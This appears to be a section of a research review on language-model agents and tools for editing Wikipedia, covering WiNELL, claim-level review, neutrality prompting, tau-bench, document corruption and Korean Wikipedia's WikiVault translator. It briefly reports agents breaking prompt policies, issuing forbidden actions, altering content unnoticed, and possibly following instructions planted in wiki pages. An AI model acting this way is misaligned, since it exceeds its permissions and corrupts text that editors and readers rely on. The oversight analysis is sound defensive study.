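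Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested the whole WiNELL system on 45 popular articles that had received more than 1,400 factual updates from people in 2024. WiNELL worked through the year in two-week periods, using only news published in each period. The researchers split every human update into single facts and checked how many also appeared in WiNELL's proposals. For example, when people updated the article about Hamilton's move to Ferrari, WiNELL's proposal contained three of their four facts, for a score of 75%.

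| What the system could use | Human facts proposed anywhere in the article | Human facts proposed in the same section |
|---|---|---|
| One search for each article | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| WiNELL's repeated searches | 34.4% | 15.4% |
| The sources that the human editors had cited | 62.2% | 30.6% |

Repeated searching clearly helped here, unlike in CLAIRE's test. But even with the right sources, WiNELL left out more than a third of the facts that people had added, and it often put facts in a different section than people had. Some of those differences in placement may be harmless, since editors could disagree about where a fact belongs.

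These percentages do not measure how many unwanted edits WiNELL proposed. A system that copied every sentence from every news report would cover nearly all the human updates but leave reviewers with a huge number of trivial edits to reject. WiNELL did worse on politicians and celebrities than on athletes and organisations. The researchers suspect that the large volume of news about politicians and celebrities makes it harder to tell what matters.

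Five experienced editors judged 100 of WiNELL's proposals. They accepted 68% unchanged and 29% with revisions, and rejected 3%. They complained most often about style and clarity, then about subjective content and insignificant changes. The result is promising for a drafting tool, but with a sample of only 100, the true rejection rate could be nearly 8%.

The acceptance rate could be high because the proposals were good, or because the editors were lenient or missed mistakes. The researchers could have separated these explanations by adding edits they knew to be false and counting how many the editors caught. Without such a test, 68% is best read as the share of proposals that looked acceptable to people who knew Wikipedia well.

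Gangi Reddy and colleagues hoped to work with Wikimedia staff to offer WiNELL to editors. English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on language models would now probably bar most of the text the tool drafts, even if an editor approved it.

### Reviewing claims before reading the new text

A reviewer who sees only the old and new versions of a paragraph has to work out which facts have changed. Martin and Van Durme (2026) try to make this easier in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* by borrowing the idea of a pull request, a proposed change to a program that other programmers inspect before accepting.

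The system splits the sources into single claims and compares each one with the article. It drops claims that the article already contains, sets aside claims that contradict it, and assigns the rest to sections. The reviewer receives a list of the new and conflicting claims along with the rewritten text. For an article about a town, the list might contain "The bypass opened in 2024" as a new claim, and "The town has 14,200 inhabitants" as a conflict with the existing figure of 12,400. The reviewer could reject the population claim without searching for it in a rewritten paragraph.

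Martin and Van Durme tested the system by adding facts from other language editions to English Wikipedia articles. They compared it with an adaptation of WiNELL that rewrote each section directly from the source text.

| Measure | Adapted WiNELL | Claim-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the sources that reached the article | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| Claims in the rewritten article that its sources supported | 83.7% | 87.8% |
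| Separate changes to approve in each article | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Length of the new article compared with the old | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |

The claim-based system did better on the first three measures, but about one in eight claims in its articles still failed an automatic check against the sources. The reviewer would have fewer separate changes to approve, but each would be long, because both systems more than doubled the length of the article. A fact from another language edition would still need a published source to satisfy the verifiability policy.

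No person reviewed the proposals in these experiments. The software left out all the conflicting claims, although an outdated population figure is the kind of mistake an update should fix. Martin and Van Durme acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the list makes editors faster or more accurate. It might make them less careful if they approve the listed claims and then only skim the paragraph that contains them.

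### Simple Article Summaries and the Foundation's position

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing Simple Article Summaries, a feature that involved far less checking. It would have shown readers a summary written by a language model at the top of an article, labeled as unverified. Readers could have opened the summary before any editor had approved it.

Some editors reacted angrily, calling the feature a "ghastly idea" and a "PR hype stunt". They worried that invented statements would damage readers' trust in Wikipedia. They also doubted that anyone needed the feature, a reasonable objection since Wikipedia articles normally begin with a summary written by volunteers. The Foundation halted the rollout the same month. It remained interested in generative AI but said it would not introduce summaries without involving editors.

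The feature fitted poorly with the AI strategy the Foundation had published in April 2025. That strategy focused on helping volunteers, for example by automating tedious parts of moderation and translation and by guiding newcomers, while leaving judgment to people. Add a link and CLAIRE fit it well. One newcomer sees each bad suggestion from Add a link and can reject it, whereas a bad summary could have misled thousands of readers before an editor noticed.

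Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia and sits on the Foundation's board, took a similar position in June 2026. He told the news agency AFP that language models invent fewer facts than they used to, but that the problem remains "very, very bad". Kitson reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026) that Wales thought agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, but "would not let it edit directly".

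WiNELL could become an alert system if it stopped before drafting the edit. It would send an editor the news report and the name of the section to update, and the editor would write the sentence. This would take longer than approving a draft, but the editor would have to read the report, whereas a reviewer can approve a fluent draft without opening the source.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested WiNELL only on popular articles, because they needed many human updates for comparison, so the available evidence doesn't yet show that it would work well for niche news. They expect it to help at least as much on neglected articles. That is plausible, since those articles may otherwise go without updates, but there may also be fewer reliable reports and fewer editors who know the subject well enough to judge a proposal.

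### What withholding write access leaves unsolved

An agent that can only propose edits can't vandalize an article or flood it with text, as an unattended bot could. But its bad proposals can still do harm by wasting reviewers' time or by persuading reviewers to accept them.

If a share p of an agent's proposals are good and each takes t minutes to check, then reviewers spend on average

t / p

minutes for each good proposal they find. About 52% of CLAIRE's flags on random facts were correct. At the annotators' speed of 6.5 minutes per fact, each real contradiction would therefore take about 12.4 minutes to find. If only one flag in ten were correct, it would take 65 minutes, and an editor might do better by reading articles without the tool. A link suggestion that takes ten seconds to judge costs only about 13 seconds per good link at 78% precision. Reviewers can thus tolerate many more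 errors from a tool whose proposals are quick to check.

A proposal tool can also produce far more work than a community can do. Estimates by Semnani and colleagues imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts. If CLAIRE checked them all and flagged the same share as in the random sample, it would produce about 150 million flags. At 6.5 minutes each, these would take roughly 16 million hours, or 65 hours for each of the 250,000 people who edit in a typical month. An operator would have to show editors only the highest-scoring flags, or only those in articles they were already working on. Editors can safely ignore the flags, because unread flags don't delay anyone's work the way a queue of edits awaiting approval does.

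Plausible but wrong proposals are a more serious problem. If 10 of an agent's 100 proposals are wrong, reviewers who catch 8 let 2 errors through, while careless reviewers who catch only 3 let 7 through.

A more accurate agent may make its reviewers less careful, because they see fewer errors to remind them to check. If only 3 in 100 suggestions deserve rejection, a reviewer may approve dozens in a row and start to assume the next one is fine. The studies of WiNELL and CLAIRE were too short to show whether this happens. An operator could measure it by occasionally giving consenting volunteers a proposal with a known error, such as a census figure with two digits swapped, and removing the proposal before it reaches an article.

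Approval can also weaken later checks. When a person accepts a proposal, the edit appears under their name. If they are an established editor, ClueBot NG normally won't revert the edit, and patrollers may check it less closely than the same edit from a new account. A visible tag on every edit made with the tool would help patrollers find these edits. It would also let the operator track how often editors revert them, as Gerlach and colleagues intended to do for Add a link.

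All of this assumes that the agent cannot save edits. CLAIRE's browser extension highlights claims and displays evidence, but a general-purpose agent might control a browser in which an editor is already logged in to Wikipedia. If the agent is only instructed to suggest edits and not publish them, it can still press the save button. Denying it access to the editor's account enforces that instruction in software.

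## Wikipedia's neutrality policy written into a model's prompt

In-prompt policies, such as an instruction to suggest edits but never publish them, take almost no effort to add. Wikipedia's policies are already written in plain English, with examples, so an operator could paste them into the prompt and hope that the model will edit like an experienced volunteer. Neutrality, one of the core content policies, is a good test of this approach because Wikipedia explains it at length and editors still argue about how to apply it.

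In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave three language models different amounts of the neutrality policy and compared the results with what Wikipedia editors had done. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows what can go wrong even when the prompt contains the right rule.

### The test sentences

The sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which other researchers published in 2020. They had searched 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 for changes that editors said they made for neutrality, and paired each biased sentence with the version that replaced it. In one pair, the editor removed the first word from a sentence that began, "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java".

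The corpus covers only biased wording, such as subjective adjectives, phrases that make a claim sound more or less believable, and assumptions about groups of people. It leaves out due weight, which *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* calls equally important and often much harder to assess. A model could therefore score perfectly on these sentences and still give opponents of the bypass five paragraphs and supporters one line.

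The labels are also imperfect. Each one reflects a single editor's decision, and the models saw each sentence without the rest of the article. The researchers who built the corpus estimated that 94.4% of the changes actually concerned bias.

### Recognising biased wording

In the first experiment, GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium had to label each edit "neutral" or "biased". One prompt gave no definition of neutrality. Another listed five short principles from Wikipedia's policy, such as not stating opinions as facts. A third listed four principles written for the kinds of wording in the corpus. Each prompt came with either ten labeled examples on the same topic or none. Every combination of model and prompt received 300 edits, half of them biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

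| Prompt, without examples | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral-Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Five principles from the policy | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Four principles on wording | 53% | 59% | 61% |

Average accuracy across all combinations, including those with examples, was 58%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of the models. Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 reason step by step after seeing 20 examples with explanations, which raised the best result only to 64%.

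The models made different mistakes with the same prompts. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the edits biased, Mistral-Medium tended to label edits neutral, and GPT-4's errors were split about evenly between the two labels. Switching models may therefore make an agent stricter or more lenient even if the policy in its prompt stays the same.

All three models did best on sentences with an obviously loaded word, like "brilliant", but they also relied on such words when they shouldn't have. GPT-4 labeled one edit biased although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should describe controversies, including criticism, so an agent that "neutralized" sentences like this one would remove information that belongs in the article.

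Averaged over all models and prompts, the labels were right for 63% of the biased edits and 53% of the neutral ones. If 5 of every 100 sentences in an article were biased, a detector with these rates would flag about 48 sentences, of which only about 3 would be biased. Ordinary sentences may be easier to classify than the neutral ones in the corpus, many of which editors had just produced by removing a loaded word. People also struggled with the task in an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, where crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

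### Rewriting biased sentences

In the second experiment, GPT-4 received the four principles on wording and 200 edits that an editor had found to be biased. It either rewrote each edit directly or critiqued it first and then revised it using the critique. The researchers tested both methods with and without an extra list of constraints meant to limit the number of changed words, although the direct prompt always included an instruction to make minimal changes.

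They then compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editor removed. Recall is the share of the editor's removals that GPT-4 also made, and precision is the share of GPT-4's removals that the editor also made.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrite | 77% | 37% |
| Direct rewrite with extra constraints | 67% | 47% |
| Critique first | 89% | 29% |
| Critique first with extra constraints | 82% | 36% |

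On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed (recall), but only 37% of its removals matched theirs (precision). The extra constraints raised precision by 7 to 10 percentage points and lowered recall by about as much. Even with the most precise prompt, editors had kept more than half of the words GPT-4 removed.

GPT-4 also added or removed about 14 words per edit, compared with about 4 for editors, not counting common words like "the". Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. One of its rewrites of the sentence about Java removed "Unfortunately" but also replaced the residents' reason, that they thought the language was out of date, with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". Another rewrite replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with a longer but no more neutral phrase about how widely recognised he was.

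Some of the additional changes were improvements. Where a sentence said that an herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions, the editor wrote "treats", which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions said "claims to treat". A low precision score is therefore partly a result of using one editor's decision as the standard. Two of the researchers read 48 rewrites and found no invented facts, though 14 contained unnecessary additions. By the earlier formula for clean trials, the true rate of invented facts could still be about 6%.

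A patroller would still have to check the unnecessary changes, because they cannot know in advance that those changes are harmless. Reading 14 changed words to find the 2 or 3 that mattered takes longer than reading 4.

### Which version readers preferred

The researchers also showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4 with the extra constraints. Participants, who didn't know which was which, judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot study that let people call the two versions comparable, they did so in 21% of cases, and the preference for GPT-4 remained.

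These participants were more like Wikipedia's readers than its editors, and typically got two of three training questions right. Experienced editors may judge differently. Those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that models' text was often too positive or promotional, and they revised it heavily before using it. The preference for GPT-4's versions is encouraging if readers are the right judges of neutrality. But it also suggests that an inexperienced reviewer may approve a rewrite because it reads well and miss a dropped fact.

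### The policy in newer models' prompts

In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) ran a related test with newer models and far more of the policy. They collected 107 sentences from the noticeboard where editors discuss neutrality disputes. A language model split the full policy, about 15,000 words, into roughly 120 rules, each with a condition and an action. A model then selected the rules that applied to each sentence. They compared rewrites made with no rules, all the rules, and only the selected ones.

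| Rules in the prompt | Violations fixed, DeepSeek-V4 | Content preserved (1–5), DeepSeek-V4 | Violations fixed, Qwen3 | Content preserved (1–5), Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| All | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only the applicable ones | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

The rules clearly helped here. DeepSeek-V4 fixed about twice as many violations with them, and Qwen3, a smaller model, seems to have left most sentences nearly unchanged without them. In the 2024 experiment, adding a few lines of policy made almost no difference to detection. The difference could be due to the fuller rules, the newer models, or the easier task of rewriting a sentence that somebody has already flagged.

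However, both models preserved less of the original content when they had the rules, and even with the best prompt they failed to fix about a third of the violations. Selecting only the applicable rules may have helped a little more than using all of them, but for DeepSeek-V4 the difference was only 5 sentences out of 107. A language model did the scoring, though two people checked 40 cases and ranked the methods in the same order as the model.

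Newer models are probably also better at detecting bias. *BAIT* (2026) tests six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on identifying which cognitive biases a news article may trigger in its readers. The models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.45 to 0.62 without examples and 0.64 to 0.69 with ten. Two human annotators scored 0.745 when compared with each other, so the models came fairly close. However, no model found exactly the right set of biases in more than 13% of articles. These results suggest that operators should include examples of past decisions in the prompt along with the policy, although news bias is not the same as Wikipedia's idea of neutrality.

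### Following a policy on every run

In all these tests, the model gives one answer about one text, whereas an agent has to follow its policy through a series of steps, on page after page.

*τ-bench* (2024) measures something closer to this. A language model plays a customer, and an agent handles the customer's request with tools that can change a company's database. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy, such as limits on when it may cancel an order. The software compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that replies politely but issues a forbidden refund fails. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

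In 2024 the benchmark's developers concluded that agents did not behave consistently enough or follow rules well enough for reliable use in real applications. Models have improved since, but researchers have also made the tests harder. A later version, τ-Knowledge, spreads a bank's information over about 700 documents, so the agent must find the right rule before it can follow it. *FraudBench* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models do poorly on this. An agent on Wikipedia could face a similar problem, because the rule that matters for an edit may be on a guideline page that isn't in the prompt.

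τ-bench also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly on all of k separate runs. For independent runs that each succeed with probability p, this chance is p^k, by the same reasoning as for a series of clean trial edits. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). At 99%, the chance is 92%.

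Across a benchmark, pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, so it also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both succeed on 90% of single runs, but over eight runs the first scores 43% and the second scores 90%. The second agent's failures are predictable, which makes it much easier to use on a wiki, since its operator can find out which kinds of pages it gets wrong and exclude them.

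Small failure rates also add up over a day's work. If the dead-link agent follows a rule on 99% of its edits and makes 50 edits a day, it will break the rule at least once on about 40% of days (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

### Adding more rules

When an agent makes a mistake, its operator may want to add a rule against it, but this works only up to a point. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested complied distinctly less often when a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Compliance also depended on a rule's position in the list, with some models following earlier rules better and others later ones.

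*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a larger test, by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, of 20 models given between 10 and 500 rules. The performance of the strongest models stayed steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. Each rule only required the model to include a given keyword, which is far simpler than judging whether a sentence is neutral. A model that can handle 100 keywords may therefore not be able to handle 100 editing policies.

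Realistic instructions are harder to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of long instructions taken from real use. These instructions mixed rules about format, style and tools with conditional rules. The review also describes a test in which models had to keep following the same rules through a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one rule, and by more than 38% with several.

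These results favour a short policy that covers one narrow task. An operator could also start a new session for each edit, with the rules at the top, instead of letting the agent work through 50 articles in one conversation. This would avoid most of the decline that occurs over a long conversation, but not the mistakes the model makes on the first turn.

### Errors that accumulate in a document

Even if the agent starts each session afresh, earlier edits remain in the article, so an error that nobody notices becomes part of the text the agent edits next time.

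Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how such errors build up. They collected real documents from 52 fields, such as recipes, computer code and accounts, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merge the files back into one, in date order. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and scored how much of the original document survived.

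Each field has its own scoring program. The one for recipes compares ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
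| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The first three, which were leading models in early 2026, had lost an average of 25% of the documents' content by the end, compared with 50% across all 19 models tested. The comparison with GPT-4o, an older model, shows how quickly models have improved, and those released since the test may do better still.

About 80% of the total damage came from round trips that each lowered the score by 10 points or more, and in between, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. In the first two interactions, only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and about 14% of the runs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had a failure this large, so a reviewer who checked only the start would usually have seen no serious errors. When the stronger models failed, they tended to alter content rather than delete it, which is harder for a reader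 to notice.

Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60% on documents of about 10,000. Four models scored an average of 6 points lower when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, though Laban and colleagues used a basic agent program and a better one might change the result.

A wiki agent with a narrow task would probably do much less damage than this. The researchers found that splitting and merging whole documents caused more errors than local changes did. On Wikipedia, other people may also correct an article between the agent's visits. Still, the experiment is a strong argument against letting a model write out a whole article to change one word, because it can introduce errors into any sentence it reproduces.

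### An illustration: a spelling-only agent

Suppose an operator wants an agent that only corrects spelling, a realistic case because English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on language models makes an exception for some copyediting. The instruction has to be narrow. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave two older models Wikipedia text with the prompt "Revise the following sentences:", and the results were harder to read by all six measures they used.

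The operator writes a policy of five rules. Software can check most of them.

| Rule in the prompt | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| Do not change any number | Yes, by comparing the numbers before and after the edit, though numbers written as words need a separate list |
| Do not change any name | Mostly, by protecting capitalized words and the targets of links, but it will miss names in lower case |
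| Do not change citations or quotations | Yes, by comparing the text inside reference tags and quotation marks |
| Change no more than three words in one edit | Yes, by counting them |
| Do not change the meaning of any sentence | No, this takes judgement |

A rule written into the prompt makes a violation less likely but can't rule it out. The model computes its answer from the whole prompt, including the article, and may give the rules too little weight. A software check runs after the model has produced its answer, applies the same test every time, and rejects the edit if the test fails. The check can have bugs, but a programmer can find and fix them, and the fix will still work after the operator changes the model or the prompt. A page that anyone can edit may contain instructions to an agent, and the check still applies if the agent follows them.

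As with link suggestions, the operator can limit the model's output, here to the misspelled word, its position and the replacement. A separate program makes the change in the saved text, so the model can't accidentally alter the rest of the article. The program only has to check the replaced words, for example by refusing any replacement inside a quotation.

Meaning is harder to protect. Suppose an article contains the sentence "The bridge is nto open to lorries." The agent should change "nto" to "not", but it writes "now". The edit passes all four software checks because it leaves every number, name, citation and quotation alone, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

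Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 corrections and 40 of them break a rule. In 25 of those, it has changed a number, name, citation or quotation, or changed too many words. In the other 15, it has changed only the meaning. If the software checks work perfectly, they block the 25, and a reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors lets 3 through. Without the software checks, the same reviewer would let 8 of the 40 through. In practice, the reviewer might catch fewer than 80% of the last 15, because the software has already removed the errors that are easiest to see.

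The operator could ask a second language model whether the meaning has changed, but that model can also be wrong, so this is not a software check in the same sense. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to judge whether documents still matched, its scores agreed only moderately with those of their specialised programs. A second model might still help by picking out doubtful corrections for a person to read first. The bot policy would normally require a person to supervise spelling corrections anyway, and that person should see the original misspelling next to the replacement, because "The bridge is now open to lorries" looks normal to anyone who hasn't seen the "nto".

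## WikiVault: translation by language model on Korean Wikipedia

Editors of Korean Wikipedia have used WikiVault, a tool built on a language model, to translate articles from English Wikipedia since spring 2025. The person who requested a translation decides whether to publish it. Translation replaces every word of a text but has to preserve its meaning, the one thing that software could not check in the spelling example.

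WikiVault is not an agent, because it doesn't choose its own articles or save edits without a person. But while only a handful of editors tried CLAIRE and WiNELL, WikiVault's users created thousands of live articles, and the rest of the community had to deal with the results.

### A large encyclopedia with few editors

According to Wikipedia, its Korean edition has 742,921 articles and 6,635 active users. That is about a tenth of English Wikipedia's articles but less than 3% of its monthly editors. Korean Wikipedia therefore has about 112 articles per active editor, compared with about 29 on English Wikipedia.

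*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* reports interviews with ten editors who had used WikiVault. One said that long-time contributors were reaching their thirties and forties and had less time to edit because of their jobs. The same editor saw few ways besides translation to create articles, since Korean-language sources are relatively scarce.

Editors already had a translation tool, Content Translation, which the Wikimedia Foundation created in 2014. According to Wikipedia's content translation tool page, a user chooses an article and another language, and the tool supplies a machine translation to work from. As of May 2024, English Wikipedia had suspended the tool for its newer editors, though they could still use it to translate out of English.

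Several Korean editors told the researchers that this tool handled templates poorly. A template is a reusable piece of page code that editors fill in, such as the box of facts at the top of a town's article. Each language edition has its own templates, and a field called "population" in one may have a different name in another, so a copied box can come out empty or broken.

The editors also disliked the tool's Korean. Korean verbs take different endings for different levels of politeness, and an encyclopedia should use one plain style throughout. Machine translation often mixed these endings, according to an essay announcing WikiVault, which the Wikipedia editor grapesurgeon summarises in *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*. One interviewee found it easier to translate an article from scratch.

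### From the English page to the Korean page

WikiVault divides the work between a language model and ordinary programs. The user opens an English article, selects the parts to translate, and can add instructions for the model. A program then tidies the page code and looks for the corresponding Korean articles and templates.

Next, the language model translates the text into the plain style. According to grapesurgeon, the model in mid-2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In templates, WikiVault translates only the names and the values editors have filled in, so differences between English and Korean template code cause less trouble. Another program then cleans up the result, for example by shortening a link that gives the same title twice.

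The user then sees the English and Korean versions side by side and can correct the Korean before publishing it or saving it as a draft. If the article already exists in Korean, the tool can keep parts of the existing page.

This division of labour is sensible because a program can look up which Korean article matches an English one, so the model only has to handle the prose. The developer also left some decisions to people. For instance, WikiVault keeps certain broken templates because an editor may want to create the missing template instead of deleting the reference to it.

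None of these steps checks whether a Korean sentence means the same as the English one, though. Software checks on numbers and citations, like those for the spelling agent, could catch some errors, but they would have to handle Korean's use of units of ten thousand for large numbers.

WikiVault can also draft an article on a subject that English Wikipedia doesn't cover. The user describes the subject, the tool searches Google for sources, and the model writes a short draft with citations. The user can approve or reject each source.

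Editors hardly used the drafting feature. From July 2025, when the logs began to distinguish the two features reliably, drafting accounted for 0.7% of the new articles made with WikiVault and 1.4% of its edits to existing ones. One editor tried it for an article on gochujang-jjigae, a Korean stew, at an event about Korean food. The draft provided a structure but relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept as sources, so the editor had to find new ones. Another editor often discarded the drafts for the same reason. Translators get both text and references from the English article, but editors who used drafting still had to find acceptable sources, which is much of the hardest work.

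### Release before debate

The idea came up in late 2024 on the Village Pump, Korean Wikipedia's main discussion page, where editors worried about the cost of running a language model. Wikimedia Korea, an association that supports the site, already paid for community software projects and agreed to fund this one. Wikipedia's WikiVault page lists Ted Yoo, a Korean Wikipedia editor, as the developer.

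The people involved did not announce the project to the wider community until editors could try it. One of them expected any mention of AI to set off a long, unproductive argument, and thought they could withdraw the tool if the response was bad. They didn't need permission, because WikiVault is a gadget, an optional add-on that users switch on for themselves. A bot that made the same edits on English Wikipedia would have needed a request, a discussion and probably a trial.

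Releasing the tool first let editors argue about something they had used. But it also meant nobody had to measure the error rate on a sample of articles beforehand, or work out how many translations a day the community could review.

Only registered users could use WikiVault, and they had to turn it on in their preferences. One editor said this hurdle was intentional, because otherwise people might quickly create large numbers of articles and leave others to clean them up. The tool also processed only one request at a time, mainly to control costs.

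Early testers worried most about who would be responsible for the text, so WikiVault displays a notice that the user must review the translation. The notice is a written rule, like a policy in a model's prompt but addressed to a person. The software publishes the article whether or not the user has read it.

At Wikimedia Korea's request, the tool also tags every edit made with it. Anyone can see the tag in an article's history, and software can list all tagged edits. If an editor copies text from a general chatbot, the page history usually shows no sign of it.

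### A quarter of the new text from 55 people

The researchers counted every tagged edit from the tool's release until 23 February 2026, a period of nearly ten months.

| | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | WikiVault's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits to articles | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text, in millions of bytes | 813.7 | 220.0 | 27.0% |

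An average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, which in Korean is several pages of text with references, while other edits added about 395 bytes on average. Patrollers therefore had nearly 60 times as much new text to check per WikiVault edit, on average, and a limit on the number of edits alone would not have accounted for most of the growth in their work.

These users were mostly veteran editors. Nearly 80% had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used WikiVault, and only about 20 people used it in an average month. The activation hurdle probably contributed to this, since editors who didn't follow community discussions might never hear of the tool.

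Interviewees described how WikiVault had helped them. One finally translated an article they had been meaning to translate for two decades. Another said a fast-changing article with hundreds of references would have been practically impossible to translate by hand. A newcomer whose mentor had recommended WikiVault thought he might otherwise have given up while learning Wikipedia's page code.

### Comparing WikiVault articles with similar ones

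To see what happened to the articles afterwards, the researchers compared them with similar articles that nobody had edited with WikiVault, with separate comparisons for new and existing articles.

The researchers paired each of 4,360 new WikiVault articles with another new article from the same week that covered the same broad topic and also had an English counterpart. They then followed each pair for twelve weeks.

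For existing articles, they could also use data from the four weeks before the first WikiVault edit. They found 1,767 pairs of articles with similar length, readership, editing activity and topics over that period, then measured how the gap within each pair changed over the next four weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any existing gap. The result can still be misleading if something else changed at the same time, such as a news event that drew both readers and a translator to an article.

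The table shows the main results. "Points" are percentage points, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

| Outcome | WikiVault articles against matched articles | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, length in week of creation | 68% longer | 57% to 80% |
| New articles, length twelve weeks later | 65% longer | 54% to 76% |
| New articles that lost text in week of creation | 13.6 points more | 11.8 to 15.5 |
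| New articles that lost text in following week | 2.0 points more | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| Existing articles, length four weeks after the edit | 2.6 times as long | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| Existing articles that lost text in week after the edit | 5.4 points more | 4.1 to 6.7 |

The new articles were clearly longer, and most of the extra text stayed, but the researchers did not match the articles by author. Veteran editors wrote most of the WikiVault articles, while beginners may have written some of the comparison articles, so experience may explain part of the difference.

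Relative to the week before, existing articles were 9.1 times as long as the matched articles in the week of the WikiVault edit, but only 4.4 times as long a week later. Removals can hardly explain the drop, because only a small minority of the articles lost any text in that second week. The articles did grow, but the exact multiples may not be reliable.

The removals may reflect routine review and article length as well as bad translation. If 20 in 100 matched articles lost text in their first week, for example, about 34 in 100 WikiVault articles did. These figures count an article as soon as anyone removes anything, and they don't show who did it or why. A translator who deletes a clumsy phrase an hour after publishing is doing the review that the notice asks for. Longer articles also contain more that someone might want to cut.

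A low removal rate wouldn't prove the articles were accurate. An editor can correct a false date without shortening the article, and unnoticed errors stay in. In the week after creation, people were slightly less likely to edit the WikiVault articles than the matched ones, by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.6). The differences in later weeks were small and inconsistent. Either the translators had fixed most problems by then, or few people were checking the articles.

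Readers might also notice and report mistakes, but an error that survived a new WikiVault article's first two weeks had fewer readers who might catch it. The new articles received about 30% more views than the matched articles in their first two weeks, but only about half as many in weeks 11 and 12.

In November 2025, the project's page listed the question of whether editors revert WikiVault edits more often than other edits. The study reports no revert rates, though, and did not directly assess whether the articles were accurate.

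### How accurate such translations are

Another translation programme, run by the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using AI. In late 2025, OKA tracked the corrections its translators made to AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs. The translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, according to *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), OKA's account of its own work. About three quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

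Most corrections therefore concerned matters such as style or formatting, but the figures include only errors the translators found. OKA concluded that nobody should publish such drafts without review.

Errors can get through even with review. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that English Wikipedia's editors have restricted OKA's translators. If editors block a translator because the text fails verification, they may delete that person's contributions unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them.

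OKA's evaluation covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. Its job advertisement specifies 5 to 20 articles, depending on their size, in a week of up to 40 hours, which allows two to eight hours each. WikiVault's users created about 25 articles a day. At nine hours each, these would have taken 225 hours a day, or 11 hours from each of the roughly 20 people who used the tool in an average month. OKA's articles may have been longer, but Korean volunteers with jobs almost certainly spent much less time on each translation.

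### Publishing first and checking later

In interviews, one newcomer said they compared WikiVault's output with the English article and a second machine translation before deciding what to change. But an experienced editor usually published translations right away and added them to a personal list to review later. Another saw little need for extensive review because they found the output hard to distinguish from their own translations.

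Wikis normally publish text before it is reviewed, but this works less well when the text is long and few people visit the page. Among the existing articles in the matched comparison group, about 1% received an edit from a person in a given week. At that rate, an article's next human edit comes after about 100 weeks on average, and it may only add a category.

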